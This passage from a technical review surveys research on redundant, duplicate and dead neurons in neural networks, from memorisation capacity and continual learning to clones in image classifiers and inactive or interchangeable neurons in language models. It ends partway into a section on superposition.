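Doubling the precision of the weights adds only 9% to the capacity, so most of the additional bits go unused. The placement of the weights matters much more. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained small add-on matrices called adapters while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Adapters in the feed-forward layers, which contain a transformer's hidden neurons, stored about 50% more than adapters of nearly the same size in the attention layers. Measured capacity also increases with longer training. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights, the capacity was 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

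In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They looked for the narrowest transformer that could memorise $N$ random facts, such as which object belongs to a given subject and relation, in up to 40,000 passes through the data. Across 11 values of $N$ between 45 and 49,920, the width needed grew only as $\log N$, so the number of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers grew as $(\log N)^2$.

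That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a trainable vector for every subject, relation and object. With a fixed number of bits per weight, $(\log N)^2$ weights cannot store $N$ independent facts when $N$ is large, so most of the information must be in the table, which grows with the data. Basareh and colleagues' result shows that the layers can be surprisingly narrow, but not that the whole network can exceed the limit on bits stored per parameter. The networks could memorise more facts when the facts followed rules, such as when a relation always held in both directions.

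All these figures describe networks trained to store as much as possible. On a task with a rule, a network can store less without wasting capacity, because the rule may take far fewer bits than the examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested networks that had room to memorise but could also learn a rule. The task was division modulo a prime number $p$, with half of all possible questions used for training. For $p=113$, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits if each is treated as random, and about 55,000 parameters should be able to memorise them.

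Small networks with more than enough capacity did not memorise first. Their accuracy on new questions rose along with their accuracy on the training questions. Larger networks showed grokking, fitting the training questions first and learning the rule later. Song and Ye explain the difference by speed. On random labels, the number of passes through the data that a network needed was about

$$12.1\,e^{11.1f},$$

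where $f$ is the share of its capacity that the labels take up. If the labels fill half the capacity, memorising takes about 3,100 passes, and if they fill a tenth it takes about 37. The time needed to learn the rule fell more slowly with size. The size at which memorising became the faster of the two was correlated with the size at which the delay began, though the two did not coincide.

Spare capacity can therefore change the course of training even if the network eventually learns the rule. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, however, the loss on new text began to fall only once the training text exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples. But larger training sets also contain more evidence about the language, so a lack of room may not be the cause. Song and Ye's small networks also learned a rule while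 they still had room to memorise.

Neither kind of experiment measures how many neurons are copies. A high capacity on random data shows how much the weights can store when the data has no pattern to compress. Copies that form while a network learns a task with a simple rule do not lower that capacity. They would matter only if they remained when the network later had to learn something else.

### Learning one task after another

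To test whether a network loses plasticity, researchers train it on a long sequence of tasks without resetting its weights. If the tasks are equally hard on average and the network gets worse at learning new ones, it has lost plasticity.

Inactive neurons often accompany the loss. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and colleagues (2023) call a neuron dormant if its average activity is at most a small fraction of its layer's average. The number of dormant neurons grew as networks were trained to play games by trial and error. Resetting these neurons during training, with new random input weights and output weights of zero, reduced their number and improved the networks' performance.

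Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found a similar pattern in long sequences of image tasks. With standard training, the share of inactive neurons rose, the rank of the layers' outputs fell, and later tasks became harder to learn. Networks kept their ability to learn when trained with continual backpropagation, a method that repeatedly resets a very small share of neurons, chosen from the least useful.

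The resets are stronger evidence than the parallel trends because the researchers intervened, but they don't show that duplicate neurons cause the loss. A reset both removes an inactive neuron and gives the network fresh random weights, and either could help. Duplicates also need different treatment, because resetting an inactive neuron leaves the output on the current data unchanged, while resetting one of two duplicates removes its contribution unless the other's outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate.

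The plasticity experiments by Joudaki and colleagues and by Ziyin and colleagues, described earlier, do not isolate the effect of copies either.

Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, tested how well such measures predict a network's accuracy on later tasks. MobileNetV3-Large, a convolutional image classifier, learned 3,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of object. After every task, Cheng compared several measures with the average accuracy on the next ten tasks. The measures and accuracy both tend to change over a long sequence, so Cheng first removed the effect of the task's position.

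| Measure after each task | Correlation with accuracy on the next ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.073 |
| Size of the weights | 0.046 |
| Share of dormant neurons | 0.034 |

"Redundancy" here is a term from the theory of data compression and does not refer to similar neurons. It measures how many different sets of predictions the network could reach with one small training step, so higher redundancy means more plasticity. Cheng estimates it from the size of the gradient on artificial images with random labels.

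Even the best measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in later accuracy, and the share of dormant neurons accounts for about 0.1%. The test is strict because removing the effect of position in the task sequence also removes any slow decline that dormant neurons may have caused. Still, at a given point in the sequence, the number of inactive neurons is a poor predictor of how well a network will learn the next few tasks.

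Earlier training can also make later learning easier. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained to memorise random sequences needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones. The sequences shared nothing that the networks could have reused, so the networks must have become better at memorisation itself.

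## Image classifiers compared across widths

The number of neurons needed to classify photographs is unknown, but researchers can train one architecture at several widths and track what the added neurons do. Casper and colleagues did this for whole networks, and Doimo and colleagues did it for the last hidden layer. Later work on redundancy builds on both studies, though their results seem at first to conflict on whether redundancy depends on regularisation.

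### From a quarter to four times the usual width

Casper and colleagues trained versions of four convolutional classifiers in which the width of every layer was multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4. They trained ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet (1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes), and ResNet-56 and a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Their hardware could not hold Inception-v3 at two or four times its width, so for those versions they widened only one layer. For all four networks, test accuracy rose with width or stayed level.

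Prunable and redundant neurons were counted at each width. The prunable count allowed 20% of the predicted labels to change, and the redundant count left 5% of a layer's variance unexplained. The gain $g$ is the average factor by which a count grows when the width doubles.

If a layer has $R$ redundant and $N$ non-redundant neurons before its width is doubled, and $R'$ and $N'$ afterwards, then $R'+N'=2(R+N)$, so $R'>2R$ exactly when $N'<2N$. A gain above 2 therefore means that the number of non-redundant neurons grows more slowly than the layer's width.

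The gain was above 2 except for redundant neurons in Inception-v3 and prunable neurons in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels. In the ImageNet networks, the number of prunable neurons grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant neurons grew at about the same rate as the network.

The gain can be high even when most of the added neurons are non-redundant. If a layer of 100 neurons has one redundant neuron and a layer of 200 has four, the gain is 4, yet 97 of the 100 added neurons are non-redundant. In Casper and colleagues' networks, the numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant neurons also rose with each doubling of width, but they less than doubled.

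A wide network can compute the same labels as a narrow one and still use all its neurons. Casper and colleagues describe data in which the first binary input always equals the parity of n others, and the label equals that first input. One neuron can compute the label from the first input alone. If n is nine, a layer of 512 neurons can instead compute it from the other inputs, with one neuron for each possible combination, and every neuron is then needed. Which solution a network reaches depends on training.

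Even so, a gain above 2 is not always an effect of training, as the earlier example of linear neurons with ten inputs showed. The same problem affects one of the experiments by Casper and colleagues, which used ten uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and layers of up to 512 ReLU neurons. For such inputs, the linear and quadratic parts of a ReLU neuron's output carry about 97% of its variance (if its bias is zero), and ten inputs allow only 65 linear and quadratic directions. At least 447 of the 512 neurons therefore count as redundant before training starts. They also tried 10,000 inputs, which allow far more such directions than the layer has neurons.

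### The same width, spent in two ways

The scale of the initial weights affected which kind of surplus neuron appeared. Casper and colleagues compared two sets of AlexNets that differed only in their initialisation scheme. In one set, wider networks withstood random deletion of neurons much better, while correlations between neurons rose only slightly. In the other, correlations and redundancy rose strongly with width, but resistance to deletion improved far less. Wider networks stayed accurate in both sets.

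The initialisation schemes do not differ by much. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, He initialisation draws weights about 1.9 times as large as Glorot (Xavier) initialisation. Drawing the weights from a uniform rather than a normal distribution gave similar results, so the scale of the weights seems to matter more than the shape of their distribution. In the networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights led to the most redundancy, as the theory of condensation predicts.

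A study that reported only one of the two counts could have concluded that one set of AlexNets developed little surplus.

Casper and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor, from ¼ to 4, and found no discernible effect on these trends. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found fewer independent neurons at higher learning rates. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because in the theory of stochastic collapse the strength of the gradient noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which Casper and colleagues kept constant. Their experiment therefore did not test the mechanism that Chen, Kunin and colleagues proposed.

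### Redundancy under random labels

Casper and colleagues also trained AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Every network of standard width or wider fitted at least 99% of the training labels. These networks can do no better than chance on new images, but the number of redundant neurons still more than doubled each time the width doubled.

This shows that redundancy is not sufficient for generalisation. Redundancy probably grows with width because memorising a fixed set of labels, like learning a rule, takes a limited number of neurons. Any neurons beyond that number can become redundant, whether or not the labels are meaningful. Redundancy may therefore explain why a wider network does no worse than a narrower one on the same data, but it cannot explain why either does well.

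Averaging noisy versions of a useful feature could improve predictions, whereas doing the same with a memorised random label only makes the wrong answer more consistent. Doimo and colleagues looked for signs of such an improvement.

### Clones in the last hidden layer

Doimo and colleagues used three main tasks. In the simplest, a fully connected network with four hidden layers of equal width learned to decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, given only the first ten principal components of the image. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used Wide-ResNet-28, a convolutional network that comes in several widths. They trained all the networks with weight decay.

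They measured the test error of random subsets of $w$ neurons from the last hidden layer of the widest network, without retraining. Small subsets improved quickly as they grew. Above a critical size $w^*$, the improvement slowed to a pattern that also held for separately trained networks of width $W$:

$$\text{error}(W)-\text{error}_\infty\;\propto\;W^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\text{error}_\infty$ is the test error of an ensemble that averages the predictions of 20 networks of the largest width. In this range, a random subset of $w$ neurons did about as well as a whole network whose last layer had $w$ neurons.

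Doimo and colleagues call a subset above the critical size a clone. A clone on its own also fits the training data with almost no error. The table's last column gives the intrinsic dimension of the layer's outputs, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curved surface where the outputs lie.

| Task | Neurons in the widest last layer | Critical size | Clones that fit side by side | Intrinsic dimension |
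|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | about 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 | 14 |

The critical sizes are approximate. Elsewhere in the same study, Doimo and colleagues put them at 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100.

Two further tests supported the idea that clones are interchangeable. A linear map from a clone reconstructed the whole layer with an $R^2$ close to 1, and the reconstruction errors of different neurons were almost uncorrelated. Below the critical size, the errors were larger and clearly correlated.

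Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, argues that the low intrinsic dimension makes this redundancy unavoidable, because the task fixes the dimension and additional neurons can only encode the same information again. The high $R^2$ is better evidence of redundancy, since a low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that a small set of neurons can linearly reconstruct the others. For example, a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, but it can wind through a hundred perpendicular directions, and then no small set of neurons is enough.

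### Two phases of training

Clones formed in two phases. In a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, the correlations between reconstruction errors fell steadily until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error, and changed little after that. During the next 20 epochs, random subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, while subsets of 64 levelled off at about 0.5%.

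The test error kept falling in the second phase, from 4.8% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 19.4% to 17.6%. According to Doimo, the improvement stopped around when the clones finished forming.

The timing fits the idea that clones improve generalisation, but the learning rate also fell during the same epochs. It followed a cosine schedule that started at 0.1. If the schedule ended at zero, as is usual, the rate fell from about 0.010 at epoch 160 to 0.002 at epoch 180. Lower learning rates reduce the noise in the weights, which can improve test accuracy with or without clones. Separating the two explanations would require comparing test error over the same epochs with a network that follows the same schedule but forms no clones.

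### What an exponent of −1/2 can show

A layer of width $W$ contains about $W/w^*$ clones. If each clone measures the same features with independent noise, the noise in their average falls as $W^{-1/2}$. The test error fell with the same exponent.

Other explanations lead to the same exponent, at least for the subsets. Suppose the contributions of all $W$ neurons to one class's score on one image have a standard deviation of $S$. For a random subset of $w$ neurons, the average contribution typically differs from that of the full layer by about

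$$\frac{S}{\sqrt w}\sqrt{1-\frac wW}.$$

This formula holds regardless of what the neurons compute or how strongly they are correlated, because the researcher chose the subset at random. Noise that shrinks roughly as $w^{-1/2}$ is therefore not evidence that the neurons are independent. The formula doesn't apply to separately trained networks, so the slope across those networks is more informative.

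For separate networks, the difficulty is that the averaging rule applies to the noise in a network's scores, while the measured quantity is the share of misclassified images. Noise pushes some correctly classified images over the boundary between two classes and some misclassified images onto the correct side. If similar numbers of images lie just on either side of the boundary, these changes largely cancel. The remaining increase in error is proportional to the square of the noise, which falls as $W^{-1}$.

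In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) found that in fully connected networks with $N$ parameters, the random variation in the output fell as $N^{-1/4}$ and the excess test error as $N^{-1/2}$. Since $N$ grows as the square of the width, these rates correspond to $W^{-1/2}$ and $W^{-1}$. Geiger and colleagues also attribute the improvement to reduced variation, and suggest averaging several networks just wide enough to fit the data instead of training a much wider one. Their networks had no weight decay, which Doimo and colleagues suggest may explain the different exponent. But the comparison shows that averaging can produce a test-error exponent other than −1/2.

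The exponent is also hard to measure. Doimo and colleagues trained DenseNet-40, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. At last-layer widths of 352, 704 and 1,408, the average test errors were 4.9%, 4.3% and 4.0%. Each doubling of the width should reduce the error by 71% as much as the previous doubling if the exponent is −1/2, and by half as much if it is −1. The two reductions were 0.6 and 0.3 points, which agrees with −1. But with an exponent of −1/2, the widest network's error would have been 3.9% instead of 4.0%, a difference of about ten of the 10,000 test images.

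The fitted exponent then depends on the error that the curve approaches. An exponent of −1 fits these three figures if the limit is 3.7%, while −1/2 fits the first two only if the limit is about 2.9%. Doimo and colleagues took the limit from an ensemble, and ensembles usually make fewer errors than their members, so the limit may be too low for single networks. That would make the measured decline look shallower than it is. The narrow range of widths also makes the exponent hard to determine, because with five clones in a layer the law covers only a fivefold range of subset sizes.

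### Which layers have to be wide

Doimo and colleagues varied the width of the last layer and the width of the rest of the network in separate experiments. When they held the last hidden layer of DenseNet-40 at 128 neurons and widened everything before it, the test error still fell at approximately the −1/2 rate. The test error stayed about the same when they widened only the last layer of the standard Wide-ResNet-28.

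The improvement therefore does not come from having more neurons to average in the last layer. Clones could still be involved, because they became smaller. In the widest network of the first experiment, 16 random neurons from the 128-neuron last layer fitted the training images with an error below 0.5% and reconstructed the layer with an $R^2$ of 0.91, so the layer had room for eight clones. Without the narrow last layer, a clone needed about 350 of 1,408 neurons, which left room for four. Either the earlier layers do the averaging and pass on a cleaner result, or they learn better features and the clones are a by-product.

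In a separate measurement, Doimo and colleagues trained networks on five separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR images and compared their predictions. The variation between networks first rose with width and then fell. It peaked at a last-layer width of 32 for Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 64 on CIFAR-100, and clones appeared at about twice those widths. This is more direct evidence than the exponent that wide networks vary less, although it doesn't show which layers the averaging happens in.

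### Where clones did not form

When Doimo and colleagues trained the same Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the error of random subsets no longer followed the −1/2 law, and the reconstruction errors stayed strongly correlated throughout training. DenseNet-40 gave the same result. Doimo and colleagues conclude that clones require regularisation.

Clones did not appear on ImageNet either. The researchers trained ResNet-50 at five widths, up to four times the standard, which gave a last layer of 8,192 neurons. Accuracy on new images rose with width from 67.0% to 79.5%, but the widest network still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Random subsets of its last layer improved faster than the −1/2 law as they grew, and the correlations between reconstruction errors did not fall during training. Even 4,096 neurons could not reproduce all the relevant variation in the other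 half of the layer.

Doimo and colleagues infer that 8,192 neurons are too few to represent ImageNet's features redundantly. That may be right, but ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR, and the networks trained on it also did not reach zero training error. Either difference could explain the lack of clones. A network of the same width that fitted all of ImageNet would show which one does. Test accuracy on ImageNet still improved with width, so a wider network can generalise better without clones.

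### Does regularisation matter?

Casper and colleagues report that data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, alone or combined, had only modest effects on the growth of prunable and redundant neurons. This seems to conflict with the finding that clones disappear without weight decay, mostly because the two groups measured different things.

The comparison by Casper and colleagues covers only AlexNet on CIFAR-10, because they trained all their Inception networks and nearly all their ResNets with weight decay. They also counted only the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which ignores the remaining 5%. Suppose 20 directions hold 96% of the variance in a 512-neuron layer, and the other 4% is spread over 300 weaker directions, each shared by a group of neurons. By the component count, at least 492 neurons would be redundant. But a subset of 100 neurons would miss many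 of the weaker directions, and its reconstruction errors would be correlated, so the layer would not consist of clones.

The strength of a regulariser also depends on the training schedule. If a component of a neuron's weights has no effect on the training loss, such as a remnant of its random initialisation, only weight decay shrinks it. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Doimo and colleagues (a decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and 200 epochs at an average learning rate of about 0.05), it shrinks by a factor of more than a hundred million. The AlexNets of Casper and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.01, which fell by 5% every epoch. At the same decay strength, about 70% of the component would remain however long training continued. This rough calculation ignores every other influence on the weights, but it suggests that weight decay had a much stronger effect in the first study than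 in the second.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, explain why such remnants matter to measurements of neuron outputs. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that a large family of changes that preserve the network's function alter the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For instance, a neuron with an output weight of zero adds a feature without changing the network's output. Two wide networks can therefore compute the same function while their hidden layers group the inputs in almost unrelated ways.

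Theiss and colleagues also give conditions under which choosing the smallest possible weights removes this freedom, so that the features' weights reflect their contribution to the function. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, so it can remove features that do not contribute to the output. Removing them will affect a test that examines every direction in which a layer varies, such as the correlation of reconstruction errors, but may hardly change a count of the largest components.

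The other main difference is that Casper and colleagues averaged redundancy over all layers, while Doimo and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer. Late in training, that layer undergoes neural collapse, in which its outputs for all training images of a class gather around a single point. According to *Position* (2025), an essay on simplified models of training, these outputs occupy only as many dimensions as there are classes, which is ten for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A few dozen random neurons would generally be enough to reconstruct such a layer, whatever its width.

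*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that neural collapse occurs in networks that end in at least two linear layers. The proof relies on low training error and weight decay, the same two conditions that Doimo and colleagues identified for clones. Their result may therefore depend on having few classes and on examining the layer next to the output. However, neural collapse does not imply duplicate neurons. Xu, Lin and colleagues point out that neither clustered layer outputs nor a low-rank weight matrix shows that individual neurons point in the same direction.

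### Layer by layer in ResNet-18

Three groups have examined the individual layers of ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues compared the filters of an ImageNet-trained version by cosine similarity, using both the filters' weights and their outputs on 512 images. The last convolutional layer was clearly condensed, with groups of similar filters, but the first layer showed no comparable grouping.

Chance cannot explain the difference, because two random filters would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.015 in the last layer, where each filter has 4,608 weights, and about 0.08 in the first, where each has 147. The first layer may have little room for copies because it has only 64 filters to detect colours and edges of every orientation. Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency that training settings can strengthen or weaken, and do not expect extreme condensation in every network.

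The last layer of one ImageNet network condenses, while Doimo and colleagues found no clones in another. Both findings can hold because condensation requires only that some filters resemble one another, whereas clones require that every sufficiently large random subset of filters contains all the layer's features. A layer with some large groups of similar filters and many unique ones would meet the first condition but not the second.

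Casper and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a layer's depth and the growth of prunable or redundant neurons in ResNet-18. When they widened a single layer of Inception-v3, these neurons increased only in that layer. Chen, Kunin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and found that the share of independent neurons rose and fell from layer to layer. They attribute this to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Two channels that receive such a sum are identical only if everything added to them is identical, so copies are harder to form there than in the layers inside a block.

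The evidence therefore does not establish a simple rule that later layers are more redundant. Much of the support for that rule comes from the last layer, which is the layer most likely to be a special case.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work reproduces parts of these findings with other measures. In the MNIST experiment by Li and Xu described earlier, wider layers did not use more directions. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), which studies how width affects the merging of separately trained networks, cites evidence that the rank of each layer's weight matrix becomes small relative to the width as a model widens. This agrees with the gains above 2 that Casper and colleagues reported.

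By one measure, Matveev and colleagues found that added width was not simply redundant in MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each. They ranked the directions in weight space by how strongly a small move along each one affects a trained network's outputs. Starting from the initial weights, they then restored the changes made by training along one direction at a time, from the top of the ranking down, until the network recovered a set accuracy. The number of directions needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while final test accuracy barely changed, ranging from 95.3% to 97.1%.

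However, these networks met neither condition for clones. Matveev and colleagues used no weight decay, and they trained for only 2,000 steps of 64 images, about two passes through MNIST, which is probably too few to fit it exactly. They trained one network per width, and the highest accuracy they tried to recover was 92%, close to what a linear classifier achieves.

In their second experiment, a teacher network with ten hidden neurons supplied the labels, and the student networks had between 3 and 20. Each neuron added 21 parameters to a student, but raised the number of necessary directions by 10.8 up to the teacher's width and by only 1.7 beyond it. These students had no weight decay either, so a wide network can become largely redundant without it when the task is simple enough. Casper and colleagues had found the same in their unregularised AlexNets, using a different measure and real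 photographs.

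## Large pretrained models and language models

The clones in small image classifiers formed only when a network fitted its training images almost perfectly, and none appeared on ImageNet. Language models are even further from fitting their training data that closely, because they usually train on far more text than they could memorise. Their neurons can still be redundant for a narrower purpose, which is the kind of redundancy that much of the evidence on large models concerns.

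### Random subsets of a pretrained layer

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset so that people can reuse it for other tasks. A common way to reuse an image classifier is to freeze its weights and train a new linear classifier, called a probe, on the outputs of its last hidden layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained such probes on random subsets of that layer's neurons. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Different random subsets of the same size did about equally well, so the useful information did not sit in a few special neurons. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy and measure it as

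$$\mathrm{DR}=1-\frac{k_{\min}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $k_{\min}$ is the smallest number whose random subsets reach, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. For a share of 90%, their scores correspond to these numbers of neurons:

| Pretrained network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (a transformer) | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
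| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 | 102 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes, with five random subsets of each, so their numbers are coarse. Still, 50 to 200 neurons were enough for CIFAR-10 and for pet breeds, whether the layer had 384 neurons or 4,096. Telling apart 102 kinds of flower took 80% of the ResNet-50 layer. Neurons that are superfluous for one task can therefore be necessary for another. This result does not contradict the absence of clones on ImageNet, because a probe for ten classes needs only a small part of what a network learns in order to separate a thousand.

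Subsets could also be smaller when pretraining was adversarial, meaning that the network learned from images altered to mislead it. Transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet were more redundant too. Redundancy fell when Nanda and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 with a narrower last layer, and when that layer had only eight neurons, the probes needed about 90% of them. Dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect, nor did a penalty on correlations between neurons, though they tried the penalty at only one strength.

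Nanda and colleagues found that when they kept only a small subset of neurons, the loss in accuracy fell mainly on a few classes. They measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, and found that it rose as they dropped more neurons. An average loss of 9 points over ten classes could mean 9 points in each class or 90 points in one, so a layer that looks 90% redundant by average accuracy may still contain neurons that some classes depend on.

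### Inactive neurons in language models

A transformer's hidden neurons are in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers. Studies that delete whole layers, attention heads or experts test whether those components are redundant, not whether individual neurons are. If two layers do similar work, a model may need only one of them, even if no two neurons within either layer are alike.

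Inactive neurons are the easiest redundant neurons to count. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it never activated across a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more dead neurons. They suggest that early layers detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and that there are few such patterns compared with the number of neurons. Some neurons counted as dead may also respond only to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each responded to just a few tokens, and a similar neuron would be counted as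 dead if its tokens were missing from the sample.

That trend with size does not hold in other model families. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and attributes this to their activation function, SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. SiLU's output is almost never exactly zero, so the number of dead neurons depends on how close to zero an output must be to count as dead. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the number. In *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025), nearly 10% of the neurons in small transformers were never active, and the share was higher with RMSprop than with stochastic gradient descent.

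Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, traced dead neurons to Muon, an optimiser now common for large language models. They counted a neuron as dead if both its typical output and its share of the weight updates were tiny compared with those of the rest of its layer. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead. Most of these were in the early layers, and fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer beyond the tenth were dead. Almost all the dead neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike, so they were probably not specialists for one kind of text. In Laguna-XS.2, which has 33.4 billion parameters, 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. The later layers consist of experts, and they found no dead neurons there.

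They attribute dead neurons to what Muon does to the gradient of a weight matrix, which has one row per neuron. Muon makes all the singular values of the update equal. If a layer has $m$ neurons and $n$ inputs, with $m>n$, the squared lengths of the update's rows then add up to $n$ (leaving aside the learning rate), but this total can be divided very unequally among the neurons. A neuron with small gradients gets a small update and stays weak, so its next gradients are small too. If $m\le n$, every row of the update has length 1, so no neuron gets a smaller update than the others. The experts in Laguna-XS.2 have fewer neurons than inputs, which fits their lack of dead neurons.

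Dewulf and colleagues then designed an optimiser, Aurora, that gives every neuron an update of equal size. It prevented dead neurons, and its advantage over Muon grew as they widened the feed-forward layers. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with Aurora averaged 57.2% on eight benchmarks, against 56.0% with Muon. A simpler method that also eliminated dead neurons averaged only 55.5% at that size, so much of Aurora's gain must come from other changes to the updates.

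### Similar neurons and interchangeable neurons

Active neurons that resemble one another are harder to find, and neurons with similar output weights are not always redundant. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes six neurons in a language model whose output weights have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73. These values are far above chance for long vectors, so the neurons push the model's predictions in related directions. But they respond to different things, such as conjunctions in mid-sentence or items in a list, so the paper calls them "aligned but not redundant".

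Other comparisons measure redundancy within a layer less directly. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matches neurons that respond alike in separately trained models, so a matched neuron may still be unique within its own model. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a set of neurons by how similar each neuron's concept is to its nearest neighbour's, but warns that neurons with similar concepts may have different functions. For example, detectors for the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish would score as similar, but a model would need both to tell the two animals apart.

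Deleting neurons in combination gives better evidence of interchangeability. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They tested one group of six that makes the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all other neurons in the six layers involved and tried all 64 on-off combinations of the six on 100 prompts.

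They measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same. If the model was certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.69 means the word's probability has fallen to 50%, and 4.6 means it has fallen to 1%.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
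| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, yet removing it barely affects the model when the other five remain. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The six neurons are all in different layers, so none is a duplicate in the sense used so far, and a search for similar neurons within one layer would miss the whole group.

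Not every group tolerates the loss of a neuron. In one group that copies words from earlier in the text, deleting a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The groups also cover only part of the model's behaviour, since a group accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

### How much of a wider layer the model uses

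Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They varied the width of the feed-forward layers from one to eight times the model dimension, which is the length of the vector passed between layers. In the 130-million-parameter model, widening the feed-forward layers from 768 to 6,144 neurons raised the effective rank of their outputs from 135 to 1,257. The participation ratio, which gives more weight to the strongest directions, rose only from 14 to 53.

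Across the three models, effective rank grew almost in proportion to width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. Extra neurons therefore kept adding directions, though mostly weak ones. In Li and Xu's MNIST networks, by contrast, wider layers used no more directions than narrow ones. The redundancy ratio $1-r_{\mathrm{eff}}/m$ barely changed with width in the language models, going from 0.82 to 0.80 in the 130-million-parameter model.

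Jha and Reagen conclude that much of the space in wide layers is underused. They did not test how much weak directions matter, and their measurements support the conclusion only if those directions matter little. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, still improved with width in their stable runs. In one version of the 250-million-parameter model, it fell from 28.9 to 25.1 to 24.3 as the width rose from 1 to 2.67 to 4 times the model dimension. The trend for the strongest directions is also uncertain. Its exponent for the 70-million-parameter model is 0.45 ± 0.78, a range that includes no growth.

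### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, a model represents more features than a layer has neurons, or than a vector has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied it in a small model that compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover them:

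$$h=W^\top x,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b).$$

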